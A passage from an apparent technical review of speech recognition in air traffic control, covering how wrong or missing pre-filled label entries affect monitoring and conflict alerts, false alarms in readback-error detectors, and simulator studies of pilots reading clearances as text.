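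Many of the other 999 wrong entries would never trigger a warning, because controllers in a busy approach sector often clear a flight to a lower level before it reaches the previous one, and the new entry replaces the wrong value. But enough could remain to make false warnings a regular nuisance, and people tend to take a warning less seriously when it is often false.

### Missing entries and out-of-date values

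If the software misses the clearance to 120 altogether, the level field still shows the previous clearance, 160. The tool then warns the controller within the first few hundred feet of descent, because the flight is leaving its recorded level. If the software had wrongly entered 100 instead, the tool would not have warned the controller until the flight levelled off at 120.

According to SKYbrary's *Route Adherence Monitoring (RAM)*, a controller may also give a new route by radio but not enter it in the system, for instance because of workload. When the aircraft follows the new route, the monitoring tool flags a deviation, and the controller has to work out why.

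A missed command can do as much damage as a wrong one. Suppose the controller clears the flight to 100, then sees crossing traffic and tells the crew to stop at 120. If the software misses the second instruction, the label still shows 100, and the monitoring tool behaves exactly as it did with the wrong entry, because the value in the field is incorrect in both cases.

Wrong entries can take more work to correct than missing ones. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues point out that correcting a wrong clearance may mean editing the route in the flight plan. A wrong entry also gives the controller a specific false belief about what the aircraft will do next. But level and route monitoring tools would not reveal a missing approach clearance or frequency change, so the controller would have to notice the omission on the display.

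Controllers who enter clearances by hand make the same two kinds of error, choosing the wrong value from a menu or forgetting an entry, but they know that the entry is their job. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues note that with pre-filling, the controller expects the software to have made the entry and may not check for a missing one.

A manual entry can also reflect what the controller meant instead of what they said. A controller who means 120 but says 100 may still enter 120 by hand. The crew reads back 100 and flies to it, and the level warning exposes the slip once the flight is a little below 120. Even perfect speech recognition would enter 100, and the tool would give no warning. Pre-filling therefore removes a safeguard against slips of the tongue.

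### Conflict prediction

Short-term conflict alert warns controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close. Such safety nets give up to two minutes' warning and rely mainly on surveillance data, according to SESAR JU. Some versions also use the cleared level from the label to predict where a climb or descent will end.

EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for European air traffic management, sets out the trade-off in its 2017 guidelines for these alerts. If the alert ignores cleared levels, a wrong or missing entry has no effect on it. It can also warn early when a flight is about to go through its cleared level into other traffic, because it does not assume the flight will level off. But it may warn unnecessarily about flights that will level off safely.

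If the alert uses cleared levels, it can give earlier and more relevant warnings when a clearance leads towards other traffic, but it will not warn about a flight going through its cleared level until that happens. The effect of a wrong entry depends on where the other aircraft are.

In the example, the wrong entry of 100 causes the alerting system to predict that the flight will descend through 110, so it may warn about the crossing aircraft. This is a false alarm if the crew levels off at 120. If the crew has set 100 by mistake, the warning is right and comes earlier than it would with the correct label.

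The reverse error is more dangerous. Suppose the controller has overlooked the aircraft at 110 and clears the flight to 100, but the software enters 120. The alert uses that entry to predict that the flight will level off above the other aircraft, so it may give no warning until the flight has gone below 120. With the correct entry, the alert could have warned the controller of the unsafe clearance early.

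EUROCONTROL advises using cleared levels for these alerts only if controllers already have to enter them systematically for other reasons. Pre-filling could help a control centre meet this condition, because it leaves fewer entries missing. But if the alert uses the labels, recognition errors can affect the alert too.

Medium-term conflict detection predicts conflicts much further ahead, up to 20 minutes according to SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025). It compares predicted flight paths, mainly to help the planning controller resolve conflicts before flights enter the sector. If the prediction uses the cleared level in the label, it will show the flight in the example heading to 100. The planning controller may then move another aircraft away from 100 unnecessarily, or plan 120 for a flight that will conflict with the one levelling off there. The system can update its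 prediction when the aircraft's actual path differs, so the error may disappear once the flight has levelled off, but the planning controller may already have acted on it.

### The next controller

The controller who gave the clearance can check the label against memory, but a colleague who takes over the flight usually didn't hear the exchange because they were on another frequency. The label may be that colleague's only record of the clearance until the pilot calls.

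Pilots who are climbing or descending normally state their cleared level when they first call a new controller. If the pilot reports descending to 120 while the label shows 100, a controller who is listening closely can ask about the difference or correct the entry. If the controller misses it, they may plan other traffic assuming that the flight will soon descend below 120.

False deviation warnings can also reach controllers who had no part in the clearance. The *Final Project Report* of the European project Precision Conformance Monitoring describes a function that warns the sectors concerned when a flight deviates from its planned path. A controller who receives such a warning can't tell from the label whether the crew or the entry is wrong, and has to ask the crew or the controller who gave the clearance.

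### Tools that work without the label

A monitoring tool is independent of recognition errors only if it does not use the label. The table shows how different tools would respond in the example, where the label reads 100 and another aircraft is at 110.

| Tool | Data used | Crew correctly levels off at 120 | Crew descends to 100 by mistake | Independent of the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-deviation warning | Actual level and label | False warning after levelling off | No warning | No |
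| Selected-level check | Autopilot setting and label | Mismatch once the crew sets 120 | No mismatch | No |
| Conflict alert with cleared level | Radar track and label | Possible false warning | Early warning | No |
| Conflict alert without cleared level | Radar track | Possible unnecessary warning during descent | Warning as the conflict approaches | Yes |
| Conflict alert with selected level | Radar track and autopilot setting | Little reason to warn | Early warning | Yes |

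Many aircraft transmit the level the crew has selected on the autopilot, so a system can compare that level with the label before the aircraft reaches it. SUST, the Swiss transport accident investigation authority, records a recommendation for an alarm when the two differ. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider, put it into service in Zurich and Geneva in December 2013. The European ATM Master Plan includes similar checks on vertical rates and selected headings.

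In the example, the check would reveal the wrong label within seconds of the crew setting 120, instead of after the flight had levelled off. This is a large improvement in the common case, where the crew is right and the label is wrong. But if the crew sets 100 by mistake, the setting matches the wrong label and the check detects neither error.

Conflict alerts can use the level the crew has selected, without relying on the label. SESAR JU describes a version that checks, before a manoeuvre begins, whether the crew intends to climb or descend to a particular level. It can detect unsafe clearances and readback errors, and it would also work if the crew set the wrong level after a correct readback. But it warns only when another aircraft is in the way, so it can't replace a check that the crew is following its clearance. Onboard collision-avoidance equipment, which is a last resort, doesn't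 use the label either.

Apart from that equipment, conflict alerts are among the last safeguards. EUROCONTROL's model policy calls them a safety net and requires planners to ignore them when calculating how much traffic a sector can handle. The same reasoning suggests that a control centre should not count on them to make up for label errors.

### What the two simulations support

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues used the Madrid and Vienna simulations as evidence that the safeguards work. In Vienna, the software met both accuracy targets for commands that belonged in a label, though its error rate of 2.4% was only just within the limit. The error rate for all commands, including air-pressure settings and other items that do not appear in the label, was 2.8%.

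The Madrid software got both the callsign and the complete command right for only 60% of the 695 commands counted in the simulation, well short of the 85% target. This was partly because the team encouraged controllers to test it with longer and more complicated instructions than usual. The commands appeared in a separate window for reference and did not go into the labels, so the errors had limited consequences. Even so, the paper's statement that the software met the requirements in both kinds of airspace is too strong.

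No wrong highlight occurred in Madrid, and the Vienna trial did not include highlighting for pilots' calls. The claim that a wrong highlight after a pilot's call has no immediate effect on safety therefore depends on the workshop's judgement.

When asked in a questionnaire whether the software increased the potential for human error, the Vienna controllers gave an average answer of 3 on a scale where 10 was the worst. Across ten questions that the team considered relevant to safety, their answers were 0.56 points more favourable with the software, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.4%). For example, they felt less at risk of forgetting something important. But none of the ten questions was about whether they had noticed wrong entries.

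Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues write that the controllers manually fixed only half of the commands that the software had failed to enter correctly. They seem to have inferred this from the 7.5% of commands that the software missed or got wrong and the 3.4% that remained wrong in the labels. The true share may be even lower, given how few corrections the click log shows.

Their better argument is that controllers leave more errors when they enter everything by hand. They compare 3.4% with the software to 11.6% without it, which overstates the gap. For manual entry they report 617 errors among 6,320 commands, which is 9.8%, and the Vienna team's revised count is lower still. Even so, controllers leave far fewer errors with the software. If those errors are no more harmful on average than manual ones, the software should reduce the risk from wrong and missing entries.

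Whether the software does more harm overall than manual entry depends on the mix of wrong and missing values, which the Vienna results don't show. Suppose wrong values made up one in ten of the 445 errors in the manual runs and half of the 198 in the supported runs. The software would do more harm overall only if a wrong value were at least five and a half times as harmful as a missing one. That is possible for cleared levels, but it seems unlikely across all the fields in a label, because many wrong entries have no consequences before the next clearance replaces them.

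The role of the monitoring tools is less certain. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues expect them to keep errors from becoming dangerous, but also write that using speech recognition to support conformance monitoring or conflict detection may require a separate, detailed assessment. Where those tools read the label, they already use data pre-filled by speech recognition. The team recommends more research on how to draw controllers' attention to doubtful entries, including by comparing labels with data sent from the aircraft. To test the tools with pre-filled labels, researchers would have to let wrong entries reach working monitoring tools and record what the controllers did next. No such test was reported for either simulation.

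## Missed errors and false alarms in readback and conflict alerts

Speech recognition can also be used for readback alerts, which compare the controller's clearance with the pilot's readback and warn the controller if they differ. If a controller clears Lufthansa 400 to climb to flight level 370 and the crew reads back 380, the warning should appear while there is still time to correct the crew. In a test on recorded Icelandic traffic, one such tool flagged 82% of the readback errors, but two-thirds of its alerts were false. Its developers expect controllers to start ignoring alerts if too many are false. They have not tested this, and the evidence from conflict alerts is mixed.

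In US studies from the 1990s, en-route controllers detected 90% of readback errors, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers 50% (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021, *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*). The errors they miss rarely cause harm. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* that US towers had one runway incursion, an unauthorised aircraft on a runway, for every 163,000 readback errors that controllers left uncorrected. Even a true alert will therefore almost never prevent an accident, so it matters a good deal how much attention false alerts take up.

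### Which mismatches deserve an alert

Chen and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the FAA, designed an alert for towers and discussed it with ten MITRE staff who were retired controllers. The retired controllers wanted to see the callsign, the clearance and the readback, with the difference marked. They rejected the idea of the alert suggesting a correction for the controller to read out, because it took away too much discretion. They agreed that the alert needed a sound, but not on whether the whole tower should hear it. They also liked the idea of delaying the alert in case the controller was about to correct the pilot.

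The HAAWAII project planned a similar alert. A yellow light would appear as soon as the software found a possible error and turn red if the controller did not react within a few seconds. A correction over the radio would cancel the alert. On the radar display, the alert would be an icon in the aircraft's label that the controller could click for details or ignore. After a set time, the system would acknowledge the alert by itself, so it would treat an unnoticed alert like one the controller had dismissed.

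Deciding which differences should trigger an alert is harder. MITRE's team went through 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at New York's Kennedy airport and found three in which the controller insisted on a correct readback. One pilot had said runway 13 left instead of 31 left, and repeated the mistake after the first correction. The other two errors were a wrong taxiway and a wrong radio frequency. Controllers let many other differences pass, such as when pilots changed the order of the instructions, left out the direction of a turn, shortened their callsigns or acknowledged a frequency change with little more than a goodbye.

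Chen and colleagues therefore proposed alerting only for differences that controllers would not tolerate, that pilots do not customarily produce and that are objectively unsafe. HAAWAII was stricter about missing units. Together with the international federation of controllers' associations, it decided to count a readback such as "three eight zero" without "flight level" as an error. Pilots left out the unit in 26% to 42% of their transmissions, depending on the airspace, so Helmke and colleagues calculated that the rule would produce at least one reported error per minute. In the same paper, they write that the controller should not get a warning in such cases, even though the readback counts as an error.

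### Results on recorded and staged exchanges

MITRE tested a simple rule on 220 instructions to hold short of a runway, recorded at Kennedy airport. Under the rule, the system would raise an alert if the readback left out the words "hold short", the runway or both. Pilots had read back 199 of the instructions completely. The software would have raised a false alert for 18 of these (9%) because it failed to recognise part or all of the readback. Even if it had caught all 21 incomplete readbacks, 18 of its 39 alerts (46%) would have been false. Controllers had also corrected many of the 21 immediately, so alerts for those would have been redundant.

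These results reflect outdated technology. The speech engine got 32% of pilots' words wrong, far more than a well-tuned engine does now.

HAAWAII's test came five years later and covered whole conversations. In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues used 6,720 transmissions recorded in Icelandic airspace in 2020, grouped into 2,200 exchanges. They searched automatically for candidates, checked by hand, and found 87 readback errors, in 4% of exchanges. They then ran the detector on both human and automatic transcripts to see where the false alarms came from.

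| Input to the detector | Errors flagged, of 87 | False alarms | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and meaning checked by people | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Words checked by people, meaning extracted by software | 82 | 113 | 58% |
| Words and meaning both from software | 71 | 145 | 67% |

Most of the false alarms arose when the software interpreted the words, not when it transcribed them. In one exchange, the controller told a flight to continue climbing to flight level 390 and to cross the waypoint RAPAX at 08:38 or later. The pilot repeated both instructions. The software failed to extract the time restriction from either transmission and treated "rapax" in the readback as a condition on the climb.

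Most of the 87 errors were also of a kind that would not worry a controller. About half were missing readbacks, and only 12% were classed simply as wrong readbacks. Controllers had left 22% of the errors, or about 19, uncorrected. If the detector caught these at the same rate as the rest, about 16 of its 216 alerts (7%) would have been for uncorrected errors. This share would be higher if the system waited to see whether the controller corrected the error before alerting, because it would drop many of the other alerts.

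Helmke and colleagues acknowledge that detecting every departure from the rules does not necessarily help a controller. A pilot who reads back a wrong frequency will usually correct the mistake alone or call again, and a controller may accept a small difference in speed. But a left turn read back as a right turn needs immediate action. The team concluded that only human-in-the-loop simulations could validate a tool for controllers, and that it was too early to say whether a 67% share of false alarms ruled out such a tool.

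In May 2022, the project also had six Icelandic controllers take turns playing controller and pilot in 76 staged exchanges based on real recordings. The detector flagged 42 of the 51 wrong readbacks and raised six false alarms, so 13% of its alerts were false, compared with 67% for the real recordings. The share was lower because two-thirds of the staged readbacks were wrong, and it does not show that the detector was more accurate. The detector flagged six of the 25 correct readbacks, or 24%, compared with about 7% of the error-free exchanges in the real recordings, although the 24% is a rough figure because there were so few correct readbacks.

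The same problem affects a more recent result. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model, Qwen3-14B, to compare Chinese controllers' instructions with pilots' replies. The model received worked examples and a smaller classifier's prediction, then labelled each pair as correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or not a readback. It was right on 91% of 1,140 pairs. It also explained each mismatch in words and offered a corrected readback, which might let a controller judge an alert faster than an icon would.

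Only 48% of the pairs in Deng and colleagues' study contained correct readbacks. The team made the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones, and controllers had transcribed the recordings by hand. Deng and colleagues do not report how many correct readbacks the system would flag as wrong, the number a controller would most want to know.

Some of the successes would also be nuisance alerts in a tower. The system labelled one readback non-standard because the pilot gave the callsign first and said goodbye before repeating the frequency, although every item was right. Controllers at Kennedy let changes of order pass. In another example, the transcript gave the callsign as "CHH 75" instead of "CHH 7566". Deng and colleagues think the audio was probably cut in the wrong place, yet they count the verdict "incorrect" as a success. In live use, the same error would give the controller an alert about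 a pilot who had said the whole callsign.

A smaller version of the model took 3.2 seconds per readback on average and was 88% accurate. Deng and colleagues compare this delay with an average of 4.7 seconds before an aircraft responds. The 1.5-second difference leaves little time for the controller to read the alert, decide whether it is correct and call the pilot.

### Why most alerts are false when errors are rare

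Suppose pilots make 1,000 readbacks and 1% of them are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct readbacks. It raises 8 true alerts for the 10 errors and about 50 false ones for the 990 correct readbacks, so only about 14% of the alerts are true. The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of readbacks that are wrong, d is the share of errors the detector catches, and f is the share of correct readbacks it flags.

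For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could raise no more than 8 false alerts for the 990 correct readbacks, so f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. Catching more errors would hardly help, because a detector that caught all ten would still raise 50 false alerts, and only 17% of its alerts would be true. HAAWAII's goal was for at least 90% of alerts to be true, which in this example would allow less than one false alert per 1,000 correct readbacks.

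The term "false alarm rate" can be confusing. HAAWAII uses it for the share of alerts that are false, which is 86% in the example, but a developer could also use it for f and advertise a rate of 5%.

The assumed 1% error rate matches older US counts, but other counts differ because researchers define errors differently. In the table, only the error rate changes and the detector stays the same.

| Source of the error rate | Wrong readbacks per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
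|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate, 1% | 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Icelandic recordings, all errors, 4% | 40 | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| Icelandic recordings, simply wrong readbacks, 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| A later US approach study, 6% | 60 | 48 | 47 | 51% |

The alerts look best when researchers count the most errors. But in the US approach study, which Chen and colleagues cite, controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. This suggests that controllers did not consider most of these errors worth correcting, although differences in method may explain part of the figure. An alert about one of them would count as true in the table even though it would be a nuisance to the controller.

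The number of alerts per hour may matter more to a controller than the share that are true. The older US studies found about one readback error per hour on each frequency, which at an error rate of 1% means about 100 readbacks an hour. The detector in the example would then raise five false alerts an hour and one true alert every 75 minutes. If controllers already corrected 60% of the errors by ear, and the detector caught the rest at its usual rate, it would flag about one error they had missed every three hours, along with about fifteen false alerts. That is a modest burden on a quiet frequency, but it would be much harder to tolerate where controllers speak almost continuously.

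### Recognition errors on both sides of the radio

A readback alert depends on the software recognizing both the clearance and the readback, and an error in either one can create a mismatch. For example, a controller might clear a flight to level 120 and the pilot might correctly read back 120. If the software transcribes the readback as 130, it raises a false alert about the pilot. If it transcribes the clearance as 130, it raises the same alert and also displays a clearance that the controller never gave. In one of HAAWAII's staged exchanges, the pilot correctly spelled out the waypoint TABEV, but the software dropped the last word, "victor", and one of the two detectors under test raised a false alert.

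If errors on the two sides are independent, the share of commands with an error on at least one side is:

E = Ec + Ep − EcEp

In 2021, Helmke and colleagues took a command error rate of 0.6% for controllers, one of the best published results, and assumed 2% for pilots, which gives a combined rate of 2.6%. If 2% of readbacks were wrong and the software detected 78% of those, 62% of its alerts would be false. To meet the project's goal of 10% false alerts, the combined error rate would have to stay below about 0.2%. On the Icelandic recordings, the software got 4.3% of controllers' commands and 9.7% of pilots' commands wrong.

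Attributing a transmission to the wrong speaker or flight can have the same effect. Pilots left out their callsigns in 6% to 19% of transmissions in the HAAWAII recordings, so the software often had to infer who was replying. In later work on the HAAWAII framework, Helmke and colleagues found that knowing whether the controller or a pilot was talking raised command recognition by up to 16 percentage points.

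Recognition errors can also hide a real mistake. If the controller says 120, the pilot reads back 130 and the software recognises 120, there is no alert. Attempts to improve recognition could make this more likely. Chen and colleagues suggest using the controller's preceding command to help recognise the pilot's reply. This makes sense for the great majority of readbacks, which are correct, but it also makes the software more likely to recognise 120 when the pilot has said something else. Developers of a readback alert would need to measure accuracy separately on wrong readbacks, since a good average could conceal this problem.

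A system can reduce false alerts by raising fewer alerts overall. *The Closed Runway Operation Prevention Device* (Chen and Kopald, 2015) describes a tool that MITRE tested with live traffic at Washington Dulles airport in summer 2014. The tool analysed only controllers' speech and sounded an alarm in the tower if a controller cleared an aircraft to use a closed runway.

Detection and false detections can rise together, as they did when this tool was tuned. The first version detected just under 70% of runway clearances in the test recordings, but it also found a clearance in over 50% of the transmissions that contained none. When the team added common pronunciations such as "clea da lan" for "cleared to land", detection rose to 85%, but false detections rose to 61%. Further work raised detection to 95% and reduced false detections to just under 17%. Most of the remaining false detections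 would not have set off the alarm, because it sounded only if the runway was also closed.

Readback alerts could have similar limits, such as covering only runways, levels and turns. This would reduce the number of false alerts, but not necessarily the share of alerts that are false, because there would also be fewer true alerts. The remaining true alerts would at least concern errors that matter.

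### What controllers do when a conflict aid misses a conflict

The readback studies did not measure how controllers work with live alerts. MITRE asked retired controllers for their opinions, the Icelandic controllers acted out short exchanges without traffic, and Deng and colleagues tested only the software. Better evidence on behaviour comes from simulator studies in which researchers made conflict-detection aids fail.

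Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported two such experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). The experiments simulated "free flight", in which pilots take over some decisions about their routes and separation. In the first, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were less likely to detect a particular conflict with it than without it.

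Some controllers in the experiment looked for the conflict without the aid, so the results show that the aid made detection worse, not just that the conflict was hard to see. The Vienna and Frankfurt trials lacked this kind of comparison. As with label errors, a missed conflict does not by itself show that the controllers were careless.

Rovira and Parasuraman compared missed conflicts with false alarms in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (2010). Twelve fully qualified controllers worked four half-hour scenarios in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and the controllers were responsible for the rest. They detected conflicts faster and more accurately with a reliable aid than without one. They detected 25% of the conflicts when the aid was prone to misses and 50% when it was prone to false alarms.

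The result for misses is consistent with controllers taking the absence of an alert to mean there was no conflict. The result for false alarms suggests that unnecessary warnings also reduced detection, perhaps because they drew attention away from the rest of the traffic or made the controllers doubt the aid. But each of the twelve controllers could face only a few failures in half-hour scenarios, so the overall decline is more convincing than the difference between 25% and 50%.

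### Do false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones?

Outside air traffic control, there is good evidence that false alarms can lead people to ignore true ones. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had undergraduates respond to alarms while working on another demanding task (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, 1995). The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded about as often as the alarms were true, so those with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them, including true ones.

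In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 undergraduates keep a target centred while an automated aid warned them of system failures. An aid prone to false alarms damaged performance more than one prone to misses. It made participants less willing to act on a warning and also changed how they behaved when there was no warning. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only their behaviour without a warning.

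Controllers at work have behaved differently. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues analysed 495 real conflict alerts from US en-route centres. They used radar tracks to determine which were true and whether the controller had changed an aircraft's path. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. If controllers had learned from false alerts to ignore the system, the centres with the most false alerts should have had more unanswered true alerts and slower responses.

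Controllers in centres with more false conflict alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were true ones, and these controllers responded no more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves rather than waiting for a warning. Wickens and colleagues concluded that false alerts did not cause a "cry wolf" effect in this setting and that the alert software needed no substantial change.

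This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that controllers will ignore false alerts, because it comes from real operations, where mistakes have consequences. But the researchers could not assign controllers to more or less reliable alerts, so other differences between the centres may have masked an effect. Controllers also left few true alerts unanswered, and such a rare failure is hard to detect in 495 cases. Even at the worst centre, 42% of alerts were true, compared with 33% for HAAWAII's detector on recorded traffic and 14% in the example with 1% errors.

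False alerts can also lead an organisation to restrict or switch off a warning before individual controllers start ignoring it. Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam in 1997, killing 228 people. To get rid of nuisance alerts, the FAA had almost entirely inhibited the ground system that should have warned the controller of the low altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the inhibition as a contributing factor. A tower getting too many false readback alerts could likewise switch them off, and controllers who relied on them would need to know.

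### From conflict alerts to readback alerts

Controllers' detection should drop less with a readback alert than it did in the experiments with conflict aids. A controller who stops scanning for conflicts may not look at the relevant pair of aircraft at all, but a controller who has just given a clearance hears the reply with or without the tool. Controllers might still put less effort into listening closely when they have the tool.

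A false readback alert is harder to dismiss than a false conflict alert. After a conflict alert, the controller can check the radar to see whether the two aircraft are converging. A readback is over by the time the alert appears, so the controller has to rely on memory, replay the recording if the system allows it, or ask the pilot to confirm. Asking is the safest choice, but each unnecessary call takes time on a shared frequency and may delay a clearance for another aircraft.

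The tool is also likely to fail when the controller most needs it. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers depended more on the alerting system when a conflict was hard to visualise. The equivalent for a readback is a mumbled or noisy transmission, which is also hard for the software to transcribe. A controller who could not quite make out the altitude might take the absence of an alert as confirmation that the readback was correct.

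A rough calculation shows how much these reactions would matter. If the controller and the tool miss errors independently, the share of readback errors that somebody corrects is:

Share corrected = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − ad)

A tower controller who catches 60% of errors by ear, and acts on every alert from a tool that flags 80% of errors, would correct 92%. If the same controller ignored half of the true alerts, the figure would be 76%, still well above the 60% corrected without the tool. But if the controller also listened less closely and caught only 30% by ear, it would be 58%, slightly worse than with no tool.

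En-route controllers have less to gain because they already catch about 90% of errors. With the same tool, a controller who caught 80% by ear and ignored half of the true alerts would correct 88%, so a small lapse in listening could cancel the benefit. The real figures would probably be somewhat worse in both settings, since unclear speech makes the controller and the software miss the same errors.

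## Simulator experiments with pilots reading clearances as text

Pilots read back clearances much more accurately when they can also see them as text. In the experiment closest to a cockpit transcript, *The Utility Of Verbal Display Redundancy In Managing Pilot's Cognitive Load* (Kratchounova, 2012) found that accuracy rose from 67% to 88%. The text was always correct, so the result doesn't show what pilots do with a wrong transcript. In two later experiments, a written clearance disagreed with the controller's voice, but the text was a digital message from the controller, not a transcript.

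### A transcript that was never wrong

For a doctorate at the University of Central Florida, Kratchounova tested 34 pilots, half with 100 to 250 flight hours and half with more than 500. They sat one at a time at a desktop simulator that flew itself, and acted as the pilot who handles the radio while a colleague flies. Each heard 20 recorded clearances for departures and arrivals around Dallas and Fort Worth, ten simpler and ten more complex. For half of each kind, the screen also showed the clearance as text.

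After each clearance, the pilot counted backwards aloud by threes for 20 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing what they had heard. Then they read the clearance back, using their own notes if they wished. When text was provided, it appeared about three seconds after the counting stopped. The text used a shorthand that many pilots partly knew, in which "CT FT.W CTR 127.0" meant "contact Fort Worth Center on 127.0".

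Kratchounova scored the readbacks from audio recordings. Altitudes, routes and destinations were worth three points each, radio frequencies and transponder codes two, and most other information one. After every readback, the pilots rated their workload on scales from 0 to 100 using the NASA Task Load Index, the questionnaire that DLR also used for Vienna.

| Clearances | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Workload without text | Workload with text |
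|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 72.1% | 92.1% | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| More complex | 63.3% | 83.5% | 57.8 | 48.9 |

Pilots did better on complex clearances with text than on simple ones without it. In the analysis that accounted for experience and first language, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% without text to 87.5% with it, and workload fell from 56.1 to 45.4. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Kratchounova describes both improvements as about 20%, but the relative gain in accuracy was about 31%. The share of a clearance that pilots left out or got wrong fell from 33% to 12%.

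The experiment probably exaggerates how much a transcript would help in flight. Pilots could not ask for a clearance to be repeated, as they would on the radio, and they had to count backwards before replying, which few pilots do when answering a real controller. When the text appeared, they could read most of the answer off the screen. The experiment therefore compares reading a clearance aloud with reconstructing it from memory and notes, so it is unsurprising that pilots did better with the text.

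Even with correct text in front of them, the pilots left out or got wrong about an eighth of the information. Part of the reason may be the shorthand, which used "<" for "after" and ">" for "before". Almost all the pilots had difficulty with these symbols. A cockpit display that spelled out the words might work better, though it would need more space and take longer to read.

In the workload ratings, mental demand fell only slightly, from 58 to 53. The largest change was on the scale for how badly pilots thought they had done, which fell from 56 to 34. They were right to feel more successful, because the text was correct and their readbacks had improved, but a pilot who read a wrong altitude off the screen might feel just as successful.

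As with simulation pilots, a controller could catch a transcription error if the pilot read it back from the screen, but not if the pilot saw it after a correct readback. Kratchounova recommends the text partly as a memory aid that pilots could consult at any time during the flight, but the controller would no longer be listening for a mistake by then.

#### Experience and first language

The text helped less and more experienced pilots about equally, although Kratchounova had expected it to help the less experienced most. Some pilots with more than 7,000 hours seemed to see it mainly as a way to check that they had written a clearance down correctly. This is a safer way to use a transcript, because the pilot starts from what they heard. The experiment could not show how well such checking works, because the text contained no software errors for pilots to find.

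English was a second language for 13 of the 34 pilots. The text improved their accuracy and workload about as much as it did for native speakers. Kratchounova writes that second-language pilots benefited the most, but this seems to reflect the participants' opinions more than their scores. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, because it included only 13 such pilots and made no attempt to balance the groups by language.

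Second-language pilots would plausibly gain more from transcripts in real operations, where controllers speak fast and the radio is noisy. But a pilot who has trouble following the controller would also have more trouble noticing an error in the transcript, so these pilots may be the most likely to be misled by one.

#### Adding errors to the text

Kratchounova assumed a perfectly accurate transcript and listed the effects of lower accuracy and pilots' trust in the technology as topics for future research. According to the dissertation, many experts recommended a separate acoustic model for each aircraft's cockpit to push accuracy above 95%. At 95%, a 40-word clearance would contain two wrong words on average. Many of these errors would be harmless, but some would affect digits.

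The same set-up could test over-reliance if the experimenter altered one altitude in one of a pilot's ten written clearances, then counted how many pilots read back the altered value. Some pilots would get that altitude wrong anyway, so a second group would have to hear the same clearance without text. The difference between the groups would show how many errors the wrong text caused. Each pilot could see only one or two such errors before becoming suspicious, so the experiment would need many more than 34 pilots.

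### Digital messages and transcripts

The other main experiments on written clearances used data link, in which the controller sends the clearance as text. The controller usually picks standard phrases from a menu, and the pilot answers by pressing a button such as WILCO ("will comply") or UNABLE. The text is the clearance itself, so if it reads "descend to 2,000", the pilot is cleared to 2,000 feet. The controller may pick the wrong altitude or the pilot may misread it, but there is no speech recognition software to introduce errors.

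A transcript is software's estimate of what the controller said, and it can be wrong. If the controller said 3,000 and the software wrote 2,000, a pilot who reads and follows the text correctly will descend to the wrong altitude. Careful reading is enough to know what a data link clearance is, but a pilot reading a transcript also has to compare it with the controller's voice.

Some data link experiments added a synthetic voice that read the message aloud. The speech and text always match because both come from the same message, so a pilot who mishears or misreads one can correct the mistake with the other. When a transcript differs from what a pilot remembers hearing, the pilot may have misheard or the software may have transcribed the controller incorrectly, and only the controller can confirm what the clearance was.

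The data link experiments show where pilots look when they have both voice and text, and which of the two they seem to use, but they cannot show how well pilots detect recognition errors.

### Written, spoken or both

In *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, Helleberg and Wickens (2003) had 15 flight instructors fly alone in a simulator in good visibility. Each flew seven trips of about 25 minutes and received 77 instructions of two to six items, such as a heading, an altitude or a radio frequency. The instructions came as text, as a synthetic voice, or as both. Pilots read each one back in full, flew it, and called out any other aircraft they saw.

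When pilots had only the voice, they could write on a clipboard, except on the last flight, when they had to rely on memory. On three of the flights, an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

| Format | Readback errors | Time to spot traffic | Looking at instruments | Looking outside | Looking at text or notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, with notes | 10% | 38 s | 56% | 19% | 14% |
| Text | 3% | 30 s | 60% | 22% | 11% |
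| Voice and text | 4% | 34 s | 60% | 22% | 11% |
| Voice, from memory | 20% | 36 s | | | |

Pilots made half as many errors with notes, but spent a lot of time looking at them. Glances at the clipboard averaged 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for glances at the text. When instructions were longer, pilots spent more time looking at the text or notes and less time looking outside, while their time on the instruments hardly changed.

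Helleberg and Wickens found that voice and text together were no better than text alone on any of the main measures, although they had thought the combination might offer the advantages of both. Pilots also held their heading and altitude less precisely with the combination, probably because a voice interrupts whatever the pilot is doing, whereas a written message can be read when the pilot has time. The pilots had not practised with the combination, though, and Helleberg and Wickens suggest that training might bring out its advantages.

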